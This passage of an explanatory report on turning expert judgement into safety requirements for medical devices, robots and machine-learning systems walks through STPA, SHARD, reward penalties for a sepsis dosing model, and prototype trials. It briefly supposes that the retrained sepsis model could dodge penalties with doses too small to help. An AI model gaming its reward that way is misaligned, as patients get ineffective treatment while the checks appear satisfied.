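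| To whom | Who is nearby, and who has the authority to change the treatment? | The pump alerts the patient's nurse, then the nurse in charge if nobody responds within five minutes, then the doctor on call |
| What | Is an alert enough? | The screen shows the reason, four hours of readings and doses, and the forecast |
| How | Which signals will people notice and understand? | The pump sounds a bedside alarm, adds an alert to the record, and follows a fallback plan set by a clinician until someone confirms that they have taken over |

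The alert drafted in the previous section went off only after two increases in the insulin rate had failed. A forecast gives staff more time, and research on driving suggests they will need it. Sujan and colleagues cite a study in which drivers took up to eight seconds to regain full control of an automated car, long enough to travel more than 200 metres on a motorway. In another study, drivers trained on an automated car's limitations still came to rely on it within a week and spent most of their time reading or on their phones. A nurse might need minutes rather than seconds, because they may be treating another patient.

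The "what" matters because people can keep their manual skills but lose track of the situation. Sujan and colleagues describe a simulator experiment with 16 Boeing 747 pilots whose instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble working out where the aircraft was without a map display, or recognising that an instrument had failed. Similarly, a nurse may be able to set an insulin rate but not know why the last three rates didn't work.

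A faulty sensor could defeat this requirement too, because the pump will not alert staff if the sensor wrongly shows a normal blood sugar level. Staff would need another way to discover the problem, such as comparing the sensor's reading with a separate blood sample at set times.

### From losses to constraints

Nancy Leveson at MIT developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to address accidents in which every part works as intended but the parts interact badly. It treats safety as a control problem. Someone or something gives commands and receives feedback, and may act wrongly because the feedback is missing or misleading. An analysis of the pump might go as follows.

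1. Losses. Stakeholders agree on what must not happen, for example that a patient dies or suffers brain damage.
2. Hazards. The analysts identify states that could lead to a loss. One is that the patient's blood sugar is dangerously low while insulin is still running.
3. Control structure. They draw who controls what, and what feedback comes back. The doctor sets a target, the nurse supervises the pump, and the pump controls the insulin. The sensor reports to the pump, and the pump's screen informs the nurse.
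4. Unsafe control actions. They take each command and ask when it would be dangerous to give it or to leave it out.
5. Causes and constraints. They work out why each unsafe action might occur, then write limits that prevent or detect it.

The fourth step uses four standard questions. Applied to the command "stop the insulin", they produce these results:

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
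| What if the command is missing? | The patient's feeding stops, but the pump keeps giving insulin |
| What if it comes when it shouldn't? | A faulty sensor reads low, so the pump stops insulin for a patient whose blood sugar is high |
| What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The pump stops the insulin an hour after feeding stops |
| What if it lasts too long or ends too soon? | Feeding starts again, but the pump leaves the insulin off |

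Clinicians' accounts of their work are especially useful for finding causes. For example, the interview remark about vomiting suggests that the nurse will look after the patient first and may not tell the pump for some time that feeding has stopped. One possible constraint is that the pump shall alert the nurse and reduce the insulin within five minutes of feeding stopping (the five minutes is again an invented figure). The pump can do this only if the feeding equipment sends it a signal. If the hospital's equipment can't, meeting the constraint depends on a nurse who is busy with a vomiting patient, and managers may have to buy different equipment.

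### A robot for mammography

MammoBot is a two-armed robot under development at the University of York. It supports people with little upper-body strength while they have a breast X-ray, because staff can't hold them in position without exposing themselves to radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* follows the robot's requirements from the first workshops to the revised list.

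The team began with the screening workflow. A radiographer mapped how it works now, and roboticists explained what the arms could safely do and where a person had to confirm an action. Representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a UK charity, described the physical and psychological difficulties of positioning. From these accounts, the team produced a diagram of the whole session, from switching on the robot to releasing the patient, and 19 initial requirements.

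The team then applied Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), in which analysts test each step against five guide words. "Omission" means something doesn't happen, and "commission" means something happens when it shouldn't. "Early" and "late" concern timing, and "value" covers wrong data or the wrong amount of force. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts found 77 possible deviations across 18 actions and decisions, and rated 33 of them as high hazards, meaning there was a direct or credible path to harm.

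The team then applied STPA, but only to human actions. They identified 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients, 19 of them high hazards, and seven general patterns of error, such as misreading the robot's status or trusting it too much. For example, a radiographer might approve a movement without reviewing the safety margins, or a patient might be in pain and unable to say so.

All 19 requirements changed, and the team added eight. Thirteen of the final 27 trace only to SHARD, seven only to STPA and seven to both. The paper argues that using either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. But the split is weak evidence for this, because it partly reflects the team's decision to leave technical faults out of the STPA.

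The changes to the requirements are more persuasive. One requirement was originally that the session stop immediately when the patient or radiographer asks. Under "omission", the analysts considered a stop request that the speech recognition misses, and under "value", a stop that reaches only some of the motors. The revised requirement is that a stop must apply to the whole system, that nobody can bypass it, and that it must use a high-priority channel that still works if the screen's software has a problem. The original requirement for the X-ray was to hold the patient's posture and report any deviation. The revised requirement is to keep the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, and both the patient and the radiographer have agreed.

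Several of the new requirements are incomplete. One calls for a "minimum stabilisation period" after the patient moves but gives no duration. Each added check also keeps the patient in an uncomfortable position for longer. Some people with spinal injuries have involuntary spasms, so requiring stillness could exclude people the robot is meant to help. Patient representatives might have noticed this, but the paper doesn't list any among the participants in the SHARD analysis. The severity ratings are qualitative and the analysis covers a modelled workflow, so nobody yet knows whether the new requirements work with real patients.

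### Different analysts, different hazards

Two competent analysts given the same task can produce different lists of hazards, which researchers call the evaluator effect. Using a group of experts reduces this effect, but the experts may share the same assumptions. In MammoBot, one team modelled the workflow, found the hazards and revised the requirements, so there is no second list to compare with theirs.

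The evaluator effect also makes it hard to compare methods fairly. In the study of surgical patients by Sujan and colleagues, the same researcher applied SHERPA and FRAM, which removes differences between analysts but lets ideas from one method influence the other. Four clinical experts contributed to the SHERPA analysis, while the FRAM analysis drew on 31 interviews and a series of workshops, so some of FRAM's richer detail may come from talking to more people. Sujan and colleagues describe their work as a critical reflection and don't claim that either method is better. A fairer test would give several analysts the same interviews, assign them to methods at random, and compare their lists with hazards that later occurred. Such a test would be slow and expensive, and serious accidents are rare.

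Large systems have the further problem of too many requirements. According to Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, STPA can produce up to a few thousand for something as complex as helicopter operations or self-driving cars with everything around them. Their solution is to rank them. Experts score each requirement on four factors, with these weights:

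score = 0.4 × type + 0.3 × regulatory gap + 0.15 × cost + 0.15 × time

A requirement scores higher if it removes the cause of a hazard (weighted 0.4), if existing regulations don't cover it (0.3), and if it is cheap (0.15) and quick (0.15) to implement. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a slow, expensive redesign that removes a cause and fills a regulatory gap scores 0.7, and a cheap, quick training course that fills a gap scores 0.6. If a regulation already covers the redesign, its score falls to 0.4, below the training course's, even though training is the weakest type of protection. The final ranking also depends on how serious the unsafe action is, which should prevent some of the worst results.

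To make the ranking less subjective, Chen and colleagues vary the scores by 10% in either direction, recalculate the ranks perhaps 1,000 times and average them. This shows whether small differences of opinion would change the order, but it can't correct an error that all the experts share. The team used the framework with the UK Civil Aviation Authority on electric aircraft that take off vertically, and the findings contributed to an official publication on operational risks.

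### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

STPA is systematic and tedious, so researchers have started using language models to draft the analyses. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes the growing literature on this practice and lists ways such a tool can fail. It may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, write a constraint too vague to test, or leave no record of which prompt produced which result.

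In one STPA tool, a language model writes the losses, hazards and control structure from a description of the system. Ordinary software then creates a slot for each combination of controller, command and STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action. The model must fill every slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies, so it can't skip a combination. Each unsafe control action then gets a slot for a constraint. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

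Eight automatic checks flag problems such as vague wording, overconfidence, unverified standards and missing links between hazards and constraints. The tool won't produce a PDF or send an email until the draft passes or an engineer gives a written reason for overriding the block. It can also compare drafts from different models. An early version matched items by their labels and reported complete disagreement when two models had merely named the same controller differently. The current version compares words but still misses many paraphrases. A method that compares meanings found match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher.

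The tool also gives the model 21 written principles, such as not inventing facts and making constraints measurable. These principles raised the average safety score by 79% on adversarial prompts held back for testing, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. The choice of model also mattered when the tool analysed its own design. A stronger pair of models identified all eight principles that govern its record-keeping and security, and a weaker pair identified three.

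These checks can help catch sloppy or untraceable work, but they can't establish that the hazards are the right ones for a particular ward. The slots cover every combination only within the control structure the model has drawn. If that structure leaves out the feeding equipment, the tool creates no slot for a stop in feeding, and the draft can still pass all eight checks. Agreement between models might not reveal the gap either, since they may share the same incomplete description. An intensive-care nurse should therefore check the control structure before the tool generates hundreds of entries from it.

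## How does expert judgement become a limit that a model can be trained and tested against?

Any intensive-care doctor would agree that dangerously low blood pressure needs treatment, but a learning algorithm can't use that judgement until someone decides how low is dangerous, what counts as treatment, and how many points the model should lose for getting it wrong. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) made these decisions in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* for the AI Clinician, which recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. The study is an early case, but it gives figures for most of the steps.

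Researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids, which fill the blood vessels, and of drugs called vasopressors, which narrow them. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood. Excess fluid builds up in the body, and excess vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke.

The system uses reinforcement learning, which searches for the choices that earn the most reward over time. It learned from records of doctors' past decisions, with a positive reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and a negative one if not. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the records covered 17,083 patients in Boston and were split into four-hour blocks. For each block, the system assigns the patient to one of 750 groups and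 suggests a dose of each treatment.

This design does not rule out an obviously dangerous dose. Yan Jia, a safety researcher at York, identified that gap as a hazard while applying AMLAS, York's assurance method for machine learning. The team's clinicians then listed actions that would be "unquestionably dangerous" (University of York, *Rewards and reprimands*, 2022). This was easier than specifying the ideal dose, which nobody knows.

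### Four dangerous decisions

The team wanted scenarios for both too much and too little of each treatment. Clinicians refined the scenarios over several rounds, drawing on the medical literature. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough sign of how full the circulation is.

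| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Data points with this condition, out of 984,269 | Clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 (3%) | 15,630 times (53.7%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose, over 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 118,869 (12%) | 2,986 times (2.5%) |
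| C | Blood pressure 55 or below, and central venous pressure 5 or below | No fluid | 661 (under 0.1%) | 356 times (about 54%) |
| D | Blood pressure 75 or above, central venous pressure 15 or above, and more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid dose, over 240 ml an hour | 9,409 (1%) | 3,517 times (37.4%) |

The experts could use only what the database recorded. Festor and colleagues call central venous pressure a poor measure of fluid volume, but it was the closest one available. They left out hazards that were harder to define, such as giving a rapid dose of fluid to someone with heart failure.

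### Comparing the model with clinicians

For each scenario, the team compared how often the model and the clinicians made the unsafe decision, using a z-test:

z = (p_AI − p_human) / √(2p(1 − p)/N)

p_AI and p_human are the shares of unsafe decisions made by the model and the clinicians, p is their average, and N is the number of data points where the patient's condition fits the scenario. If the model and the clinicians were equally likely to make the unsafe decision, z would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

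Suppose clinicians make the unsafe decision 54% of the time and the model 52% (the second figure is invented). The 29,089 data points of scenario A would give a z of about −4.8, which is strong evidence of a difference. The 661 of scenario C would give −0.7, which could easily be chance. In the real results, the model made significantly fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians in A, B and D but not in C, which may have had too few cases to tell.

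The test treats every data point as independent, but many come from the same patient a few hours apart, so the evidence is probably weaker than the z-values indicate.

### Adding a penalty

The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a clinician's recorded decision matched one of the four scenarios, and retrained the model on the altered records. The training method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward of each dose for each kind of patient. Penalties therefore lower a dose's estimated reward, even if the patients who received it often survived.

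| Who chose the doses | Unsafe decisions | Share of all data points | Change from clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.0% | −6.6% |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 1.9% | −11.9% |

The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total in the paper. Some decisions may belong to two scenarios, or one of the figures may be wrong. If 22,489 were the correct total, the retrained model's reduction would be about 16%.

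The improvement is modest in either case. The conditions for an unsafe decision arose in at most 158,028 data points, and the retrained model still made an unsafe decision in at least 12% of them. A penalty discourages a choice without forbidding it, so the retrained model still lacks fixed rules, which was the hazard Jia had identified. Developers could add a filter that removes the listed doses before the model chooses. That would reduce the number of unsafe decisions to zero, but it would also apply the rule to any patient for whom it is wrong.

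### Why the fall from 99.5 to 90 is hard to read

Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy, which is the average total reward from following its choices throughout. The clinicians' policy scored 0, the original model 99.5 and the retrained model 90. They conclude that the safety constraints did not substantially impair the model.

The two models' scores are hard to compare because they come from different reward functions. If survival earns 100 points, death loses 100 and later rewards are not discounted, a patient who survives after one unsafe decision scores 100 points under the old reward and 70 under the new one. On the same assumptions, the drop of 9.5 points could mean that survival stayed the same and the retrained model made about one unsafe decision for every three patients, or that it made no unsafe decisions and survival fell by almost five percentage points.

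Festor and colleagues acknowledge that a harsher reward should lower the score, but point out that 90 is still far above the clinicians' score without penalties. A clearer comparison would score both models on survival alone and report the penalties separately.

The estimates are also uncertain. Nobody treated a patient according to either model, so the team used off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's results from records of other people's decisions. The scores may help rank policies, but they are not believable as survival rates. On the scale above, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports hospital mortality of over 40% from septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis.

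### Poor practice, or a poor requirement?

In scenario A, clinicians did what the requirement defines as unsafe in 53.7% of cases. More than half of these patients may have gone without treatment they needed, or the clinicians may have had good reasons that the requirement leaves out.

Festor and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. They trained another model to predict when clinicians would make an unsafe decision, and examined which patient characteristics it relied on. In scenario A, the untreated patients tended to have less organ failure, lower lactate (high levels suggest that organs lack blood) and no sedation. Doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. The team had tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but some people at the end of life probably remained in the data. Doctors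 also sometimes keep blood pressure high deliberately, for instance after some brain haemorrhages.

HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU* reports that clinicians who tried a version of the system similarly worried that it lacked broader information, such as the patient's general appearance.

Poor practice is still a plausible explanation. Festor and colleagues mention time pressure and limited resources, and suggest that some very sick patients in scenario B stayed on high vasopressor doses by mistake. Several kinds of evidence could help tell the two explanations apart.

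| Evidence | Poor practice would predict | Missing context would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care doctors read the notes of randomly chosen untreated patients, without knowing who survived | The notes give no reason, and the reviewers would have treated the patient | The notes mention end-of-life care, a faulty reading or a deliberate target |
| Minute-by-minute blood pressure | The pressure stays low for hours | It recovers within minutes, or treatment starts soon afterwards |
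| Staffing records | Untreated cases are more common when the unit is short of staff | Staffing makes little difference |
| Questions to clinicians at the bedside | They agree that the patient needs more treatment | They reject the suggested dose and can explain why |

The second row matters because a four-hour block can hide a short dip in pressure or a 20-minute delay. The answer may also be a mixture, in which case the notes would help the team write exceptions into the requirement.

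Comparing survival in the existing records would be less useful, because if doctors mostly withhold treatment from patients who are less ill, the untreated group may do better even when treatment helps. Festor and colleagues did not assess the outcomes of the decisions they called unsafe, so their study doesn't show that avoiding those decisions saves lives.

A randomised trial can test a treatment rule more directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* describes VASSPR, a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The hospitals alternate between a low and a high threshold for adding vasopressin, a second vasopressor, and the researchers compare deaths within 28 days. *ARISE FLUIDS* (Morgenstern, 2026) appraises another trial that compared early vasopressors and restricted fluids with larger volumes of fluid. Trials can test thresholds on which doctors disagree, but no one could ethically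 randomise patients to go untreated at a blood pressure of 40.

### Where the numbers came from

There is no agreed definition of low blood pressure. The traditional target in sepsis is above 65, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes growing doubt that one target suits everyone. The team's choice of 55 limited scenario A to more extreme cases. They repeated the comparison across a range of thresholds and got the same pattern, so the finding that the model made fewer unsafe decisions doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

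Changing the threshold doesn't fix a poor definition of treatment, however. In scenario A, 20 ml of fluid an hour is unsafe and 21 ml is acceptable, and any dose of vasopressor, no matter how small, also avoids the penalty. The retrained model recommended more low-dose vasopressors. Festor and colleagues suggest the change was a response to untreated low pressure, and a low dose may well be right for many of these patients. But a model could also reduce its penalties with doses too small to help anyone. The team would need to check whether the recommended doses would bring the pressure back up.

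Trial and error showed that a 30-point penalty was "necessary and sufficient" to change the model's behaviour. The penalty is the same in all four scenarios, and it reflects how the algorithm responds rather than how much harm each decision does. On the scale assumed above, 30 points are worth 15 percentage points of survival, so the model would still choose an unsafe dose if the predicted gain in survival were larger than that. Developers could ask clinicians whether they would accept this trade, and the answer might differ between scenarios.

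Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, build the reward using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers it from recorded behaviour, and combine causes of death with indicators from treatment guidelines. This involves less hand-tuning, but a reward inferred from doctors' behaviour may also reflect their mistakes.

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), an earlier York study of another sepsis model, shows how technical choices can shape a threshold. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant analysed the hazards of vasopressor treatment. One hazard was a sudden change in dose, which can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. The resulting requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice".

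The team counted a change as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kg per minute. They added a penalty to the training objective that was proportional to the excess:

penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The constant λ controls how strict the penalty is. The modified model also takes the change from the previous dose as an input. In the test data, 3% of patients had a sudden change in dose under their clinicians' treatment. The original model would have caused a sudden change in 35% of patients, and the modified model in 8%.

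The 0.75 limit has some medical basis, since doctors already consider doses over 0.5 high. It also fits the model's five dose levels, whose typical values are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. Only a jump between the lowest and highest levels exceeds the limit. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786, a change of 0.746, isn't penalised, although it would hardly be safer for the patient. Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met at 8%, but that is nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and the requirement doesn't define "close".

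Jia and colleagues take recorded practice as the standard the model should approach, while Festor and colleagues penalise parts of it. Either can be reasonable, but developers need to justify the choice for each hazard and revisit it as medicine changes. For example, the latest international sepsis guidelines, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), contain 129 statements, 46 of them on matters the previous edition did not address.

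### What has happened since

The Imperial team planned to move from old records to live patients in stages. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study in two NHS trusts that would first run the system in "shadow mode", hiding its recommendations from the doctors on duty, and later display them. According to the trial listing on MedPath, a follow-up study, XP2, would ask clinicians at each evaluation whether the suggested dose was too high or too low, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. Their answers could reveal missing context. The registry copy *AI Clinician XP2* lists a planned enrolment of 64 and a status of "unknown", and was last updated in February 2023. The team also tested doctors' reactions to the system in a simulated intensive care unit.

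Other researchers have applied reinforcement learning to narrower questions. OVISS studied when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, it favoured starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kg per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, urges caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than earlier trials would suggest. In November 2026, *Septischer Schock* in Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported that earlier vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock. That doesn't rule out a benefit from timing it for each patient, as OVISS proposed, but it makes a large benefit less likely.

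The evidence for newer systems has the same problem. VentPilot, published in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings and was trained partly on intensive-care doctors' preferences. Patients whose care resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in one hospital's data and 3.1 more in another's. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) explains that nobody had assigned these patients to VentPilot's advice, so the figures don't show that following it helped.

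### Using human eyesight as the limit

Whether a photograph contains a car has a known answer, unlike the right dose in sepsis, so researchers can measure where human judgement begins to fail and use that point as a requirement. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, did this for eight kinds of image degradation, including frost, blur and changes in brightness. They chose the eight with a hazard checklist for computer vision that uses guide words, much as SHARD does.

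About 2,000 people recruited online saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. The team scored the damage to each image from 0 (no visible loss of quality) towards 1 (almost all the visual information lost), then found the level at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost this was 0.84, which gave the requirement:

accuracy on frosted images with damage up to 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original images

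A second requirement, for consistency, is that frost with a damage score of up to 0.91 should not make the model change its answers more often than minimal frost does, whether or not the answers are right. Developers can test this without correctly labelled images.

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. For example, when the team added random noise to images, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61. To pass, the fall plus 1.645 standard errors had to be zero or less, and for ResNet50 it was about 1.45. Even a model that did equally well on clear and damaged images would fail, because passing required doing better on the damaged ones by more than the margin of error. A requirement that allowed a loss of, say, two percentage points would be more useful for separating small losses from serious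 ones, and ResNet50 would pass it for noise.

The requirement also compares the model's accuracy on altered images with its accuracy on clear ones. In a small example in the paper, ResNet50 meets the accuracy requirement by correctly identifying a third of the images in each group. People set the range of damage, but a developer still has to specify how accurate the model must be on clear images.

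The human limit depends on how researchers measure it. For frost it was 0.84 on one set of photographs and 0.61 on another with much lower resolution, so a carmaker would need new measurements for its own cameras and roads. Viewing a still image for a fifth of a second is also a poor imitation of driving. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe the same idea with a human driver as the benchmark, and a driver can watch a moving scene for several seconds.

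Matching human performance may not be enough either. Beyond a damage score of 0.84, the accuracy requirement no longer applies, because people start to make mistakes there too. But a car must still stop for a pedestrian whom drivers struggle to see at night, so the safety requirement may have to include better-than-human vision or a lower speed.

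## What do people learn about their requirements by trying a prototype?

A requirement with a number in it is often a guess about how people will use a machine. The draft alert for the insulin pump, for example, was based on the assumption that nine nurses in ten could read the recent dose changes from a screen in ten seconds, although no such screen existed. Interviews can't settle whether they could. The Norwegian clinicians struggled to say which explanations they needed for cerebral palsy predictions, and gave useful answers only once they saw real explanations. A prototype gives people something to react to before developers have built the whole system.

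### Mock-ups, hidden operators and working models

| Prototype | What it might be for the insulin pump | Requirements it can test | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper or screen mock-up | Drawings of the screens, or screens that change when someone taps them | Wording, layout, the order of steps, missing information | How the pump behaves over time |
| Wizard of Oz | A realistic screen, with a hidden researcher choosing the doses and alerts | What nurses want to know at a handover, and how they react to a wrong dose | Whether software could choose the same doses as quickly |
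| Working model with limited functions | The real dosing software connected to a simulated patient | Timing, sequences of key presses, the errors the software really makes | Anything the developers left out, which is often error handling |

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden researcher performs a function that nobody has built yet, so a team can try it out with users. The researcher can also make a particular mistake at a chosen moment, such as raising a pump's dose after a false reading. But a person who understands the patient makes different mistakes from a dosing algorithm, so the method can't show how often the real pump would be wrong. Researchers should tell participants afterwards that a person was choosing the doses. A team working on a chatbot can often skip the hidden person, because it can produce a working prototype within hours by prompting an existing language model.

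In *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of experiments on requirements, Kwan and Berry distinguish throwaway prototypes, which a team discards once the requirements have settled, from evolutionary ones, which grow into the product. An evolutionary prototype carries an extra risk for a safety-critical device, because the team may write the first version without checks for failed sensors or lost power and then forget to add them.

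### Trials that change the requirements and trials that test against them

The aim of a formative trial is to improve the design and the requirements. A few nurses try the mock-up, and the team notes where they hesitate, makes changes and invites other nurses to try the new version. If two nurses ask which of the patient's infusions contain sugar, the team may add a requirement that the screen list those infusions.

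A summative trial checks a finished design against requirements the team has already fixed. Participants should resemble the eventual users and should not have helped in earlier rounds, because people who shaped a screen already know how to read it. To test the ten-second requirement, the team would set the pass mark beforehand, show each nurse the same screens and count correct answers. If the team lowers the pass mark after seeing the results, the trial becomes formative and the team needs to run a new summative one. Regulators have their own rules for testing medical devices with users.

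### An experiment from 1982

In the best-known experiment on prototyping, seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, each wrote an interactive program for estimating the cost of software projects. In *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984) compared four teams that wrote specifications first with three that built prototypes. According to Kwan and Berry, the specifying teams presented their requirements in week 3 and a design in week 6. The prototyping teams wrote neither document but demonstrated a prototype in week 5. The course leaders gave every team feedback.

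After ten weeks, Boehm and colleagues tried out the finished programs and scored them from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the averages:

| Average per team | Prototyping | Specifying |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 325 | 584 |
| Lines of code | 2,064 | 3,391 |
| Ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |
| Ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
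| Robustness (protection from crashes and lost data) | 3.89 | 5.13 |
| Functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |

The prototyping teams did about 45% less work and wrote about 40% less code than the specifying teams, but scored almost the same overall. Some of that saving probably had causes other than prototyping. Kwan and Berry counted 11 people in total on the four specifying teams and seven on the three prototyping teams, so the saving per person was closer to 34%. The prototyping teams also had more programming experience, an average of 53 months against 36. With only seven teams, one very good or very weak student could shift the results.

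The lower score for robustness is a concern for safety work, because people who try a prototype notice an awkward menu at once but may never see what happens when the program loses its data. Kwan and Berry also report that a specifying team would happily accept a new feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would add it only if there was time. The prototyping team's approach keeps a program small, but it could also lead the team to drop a safeguard that nobody would miss in a demonstration.

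Mathiassen and colleagues repeated the exercise in 1990 with two teams at Aalborg University in Denmark, this time combining both methods. At each stage, the teams identified the biggest risk and then wrote a specification or built a prototype to reduce it. Their programs scored higher than the 1982 averages on all four qualities, including 7.84 for robustness and 7.00 for ease of use. However, these teams had better computers and spent 743 hours on average, and two of the three scorers had supervised the teams. Mathiassen and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. In both experiments the researchers scored the programs themselves, so the results show how prototyping changes a program but give little evidence on whether it uncovers what users need.

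### Pressing the buttons on an infusion pump

Research on infusion pumps without AI shows how a prototype can expose a faulty requirement as well as a faulty design. In *PVSio-web*, Oladimeji, Masci and colleagues describe a tool that lets a designer load a picture of a pump, mark the buttons and link them to a mathematical model of the pump's behaviour. Anyone can then click the buttons and watch the display. A theorem prover, which is software that checks logical proofs, can use the same model to test whether a requirement holds in every state the model can reach.

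*Model-Based Development of the Generic PCA Infusion Pump User Interface Prototype* (Masci, Ayoub and colleagues, 2013) started from 97 safety requirements that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had released for a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief. Almost half concerned the user interface, but the team still found gaps. For example, none required the pump to block key sequences that produce an illegal number, such as one with two decimal points, or to display "1" rather than "1.0", which a hurried nurse may read as 10. The team proved that its number-entry design met five of the FDA's requirements, then built a tablet prototype. They suggest using the prototype to discuss the design with human-factors specialists, but report no trial with them. In *A Generic User Interface Architecture for Analyzing Use Hazards*, Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014), two of them from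 the FDA, designed a generic interface meant to represent many types of pump.

Expert users did take part in the work by Harrison, Masci and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of User Interface Software*, which examined a pump already on sale. They helped to explore the simulation and compare it with the real device. The team then checked nine requirements, five from the FDA and four based on principles of good interface design. Several failed at first:

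- Any data entry should be reversible. With the rate at 99.9, pressing "up" once gives 100, but pressing "down" once then gives 99, because the step is 0.1 below 100 and 1 from there upwards. The manufacturer fixed this in later software.
- Changing a setting should take at least two steps, so that nobody does it by accident. This was true of the volume and the time, but true of the infusion rate only if the clinician had locked it before starting.
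- A change of mode should be visible. Two modes had the same heading, "volume to be infused", but in one the arrow keys changed the volume and in the other they moved through a menu.

The second failure depends on what nurses do. The pump reminds them to lock the rate, and Harrison and colleagues say that someone must check whether the hospital's staff do so. In Jackson's terms, "nurses lock the rate" belongs in D, the assumptions about the environment.

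The team excludes the third case so that the proof can go through, suggesting that experts might find the rest of the two screens different enough to prevent confusion. The proof can't support that prediction about nurses, but a formative trial could, by asking nurses to change the volume in each mode and counting how many press the wrong key. Harrison and colleagues leave open whether the nine requirements are right for the place where staff will use the pump.

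### A prototype that writes police reports

The Netherlands Police's prototype Police2Report uses generative AI to turn transcripts of audio recordings into police reports. *Requirements Elicitation for Prototype-driven AI Engineering*, by van Vliet, Westerkamp and colleagues, presents PRE4AIM, a method they developed to gather requirements for Police2Report. They held nine interviews with ten people, including an interrogator, software architects, a legal adviser, an ethics adviser and an AI safety expert. Each interview began with questions about the person's background, then their speciality, and included a full demonstration of the prototype.

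The team used three phases of interviews to learn what people wanted from the system, then to identify obstacles and opportunities, and finally to find solutions. The first phase produced 23 requirements. Nine described functions, eight concerned qualities such as accuracy, four concerned performance, and two were constraints. The team took 18 of the 23 into the later phases.

One requirement was that users should control the system's output. This looked incomplete once people considered an officer who approves everything. In the second phase, participants warned that officers might lose their writing skills or become lazy. In the third, they proposed that officers correct the draft as part of quality control, and that hidden checks test whether officers use the system as intended.

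Van Vliet and colleagues also found two barriers that might have stopped the project later. Nobody knew whether a generated report would be valid in the legal steps that follow, and the prototype sent data to third parties, which the police do not allow. The second barrier came from a specific design decision, which people could object to because they had an actual design in front of them.

The study doesn't show how much the prototype contributed, because every interview combined questions with a demonstration and there was no comparison group. Participants watched the system rather than using it for their own work, and the team completed only one round. No prosecutor, judge, defence lawyer or suspect took part, although they would know most about whether a generated report is fit for court.

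### Criteria that change as people read

A related difficulty is that people judging a language model's output change their idea of what is acceptable as they read it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They asked nine software practitioners to write automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user grade some outputs as good or bad, and selects the checks that best match the grades. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

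Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a type of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant wondered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

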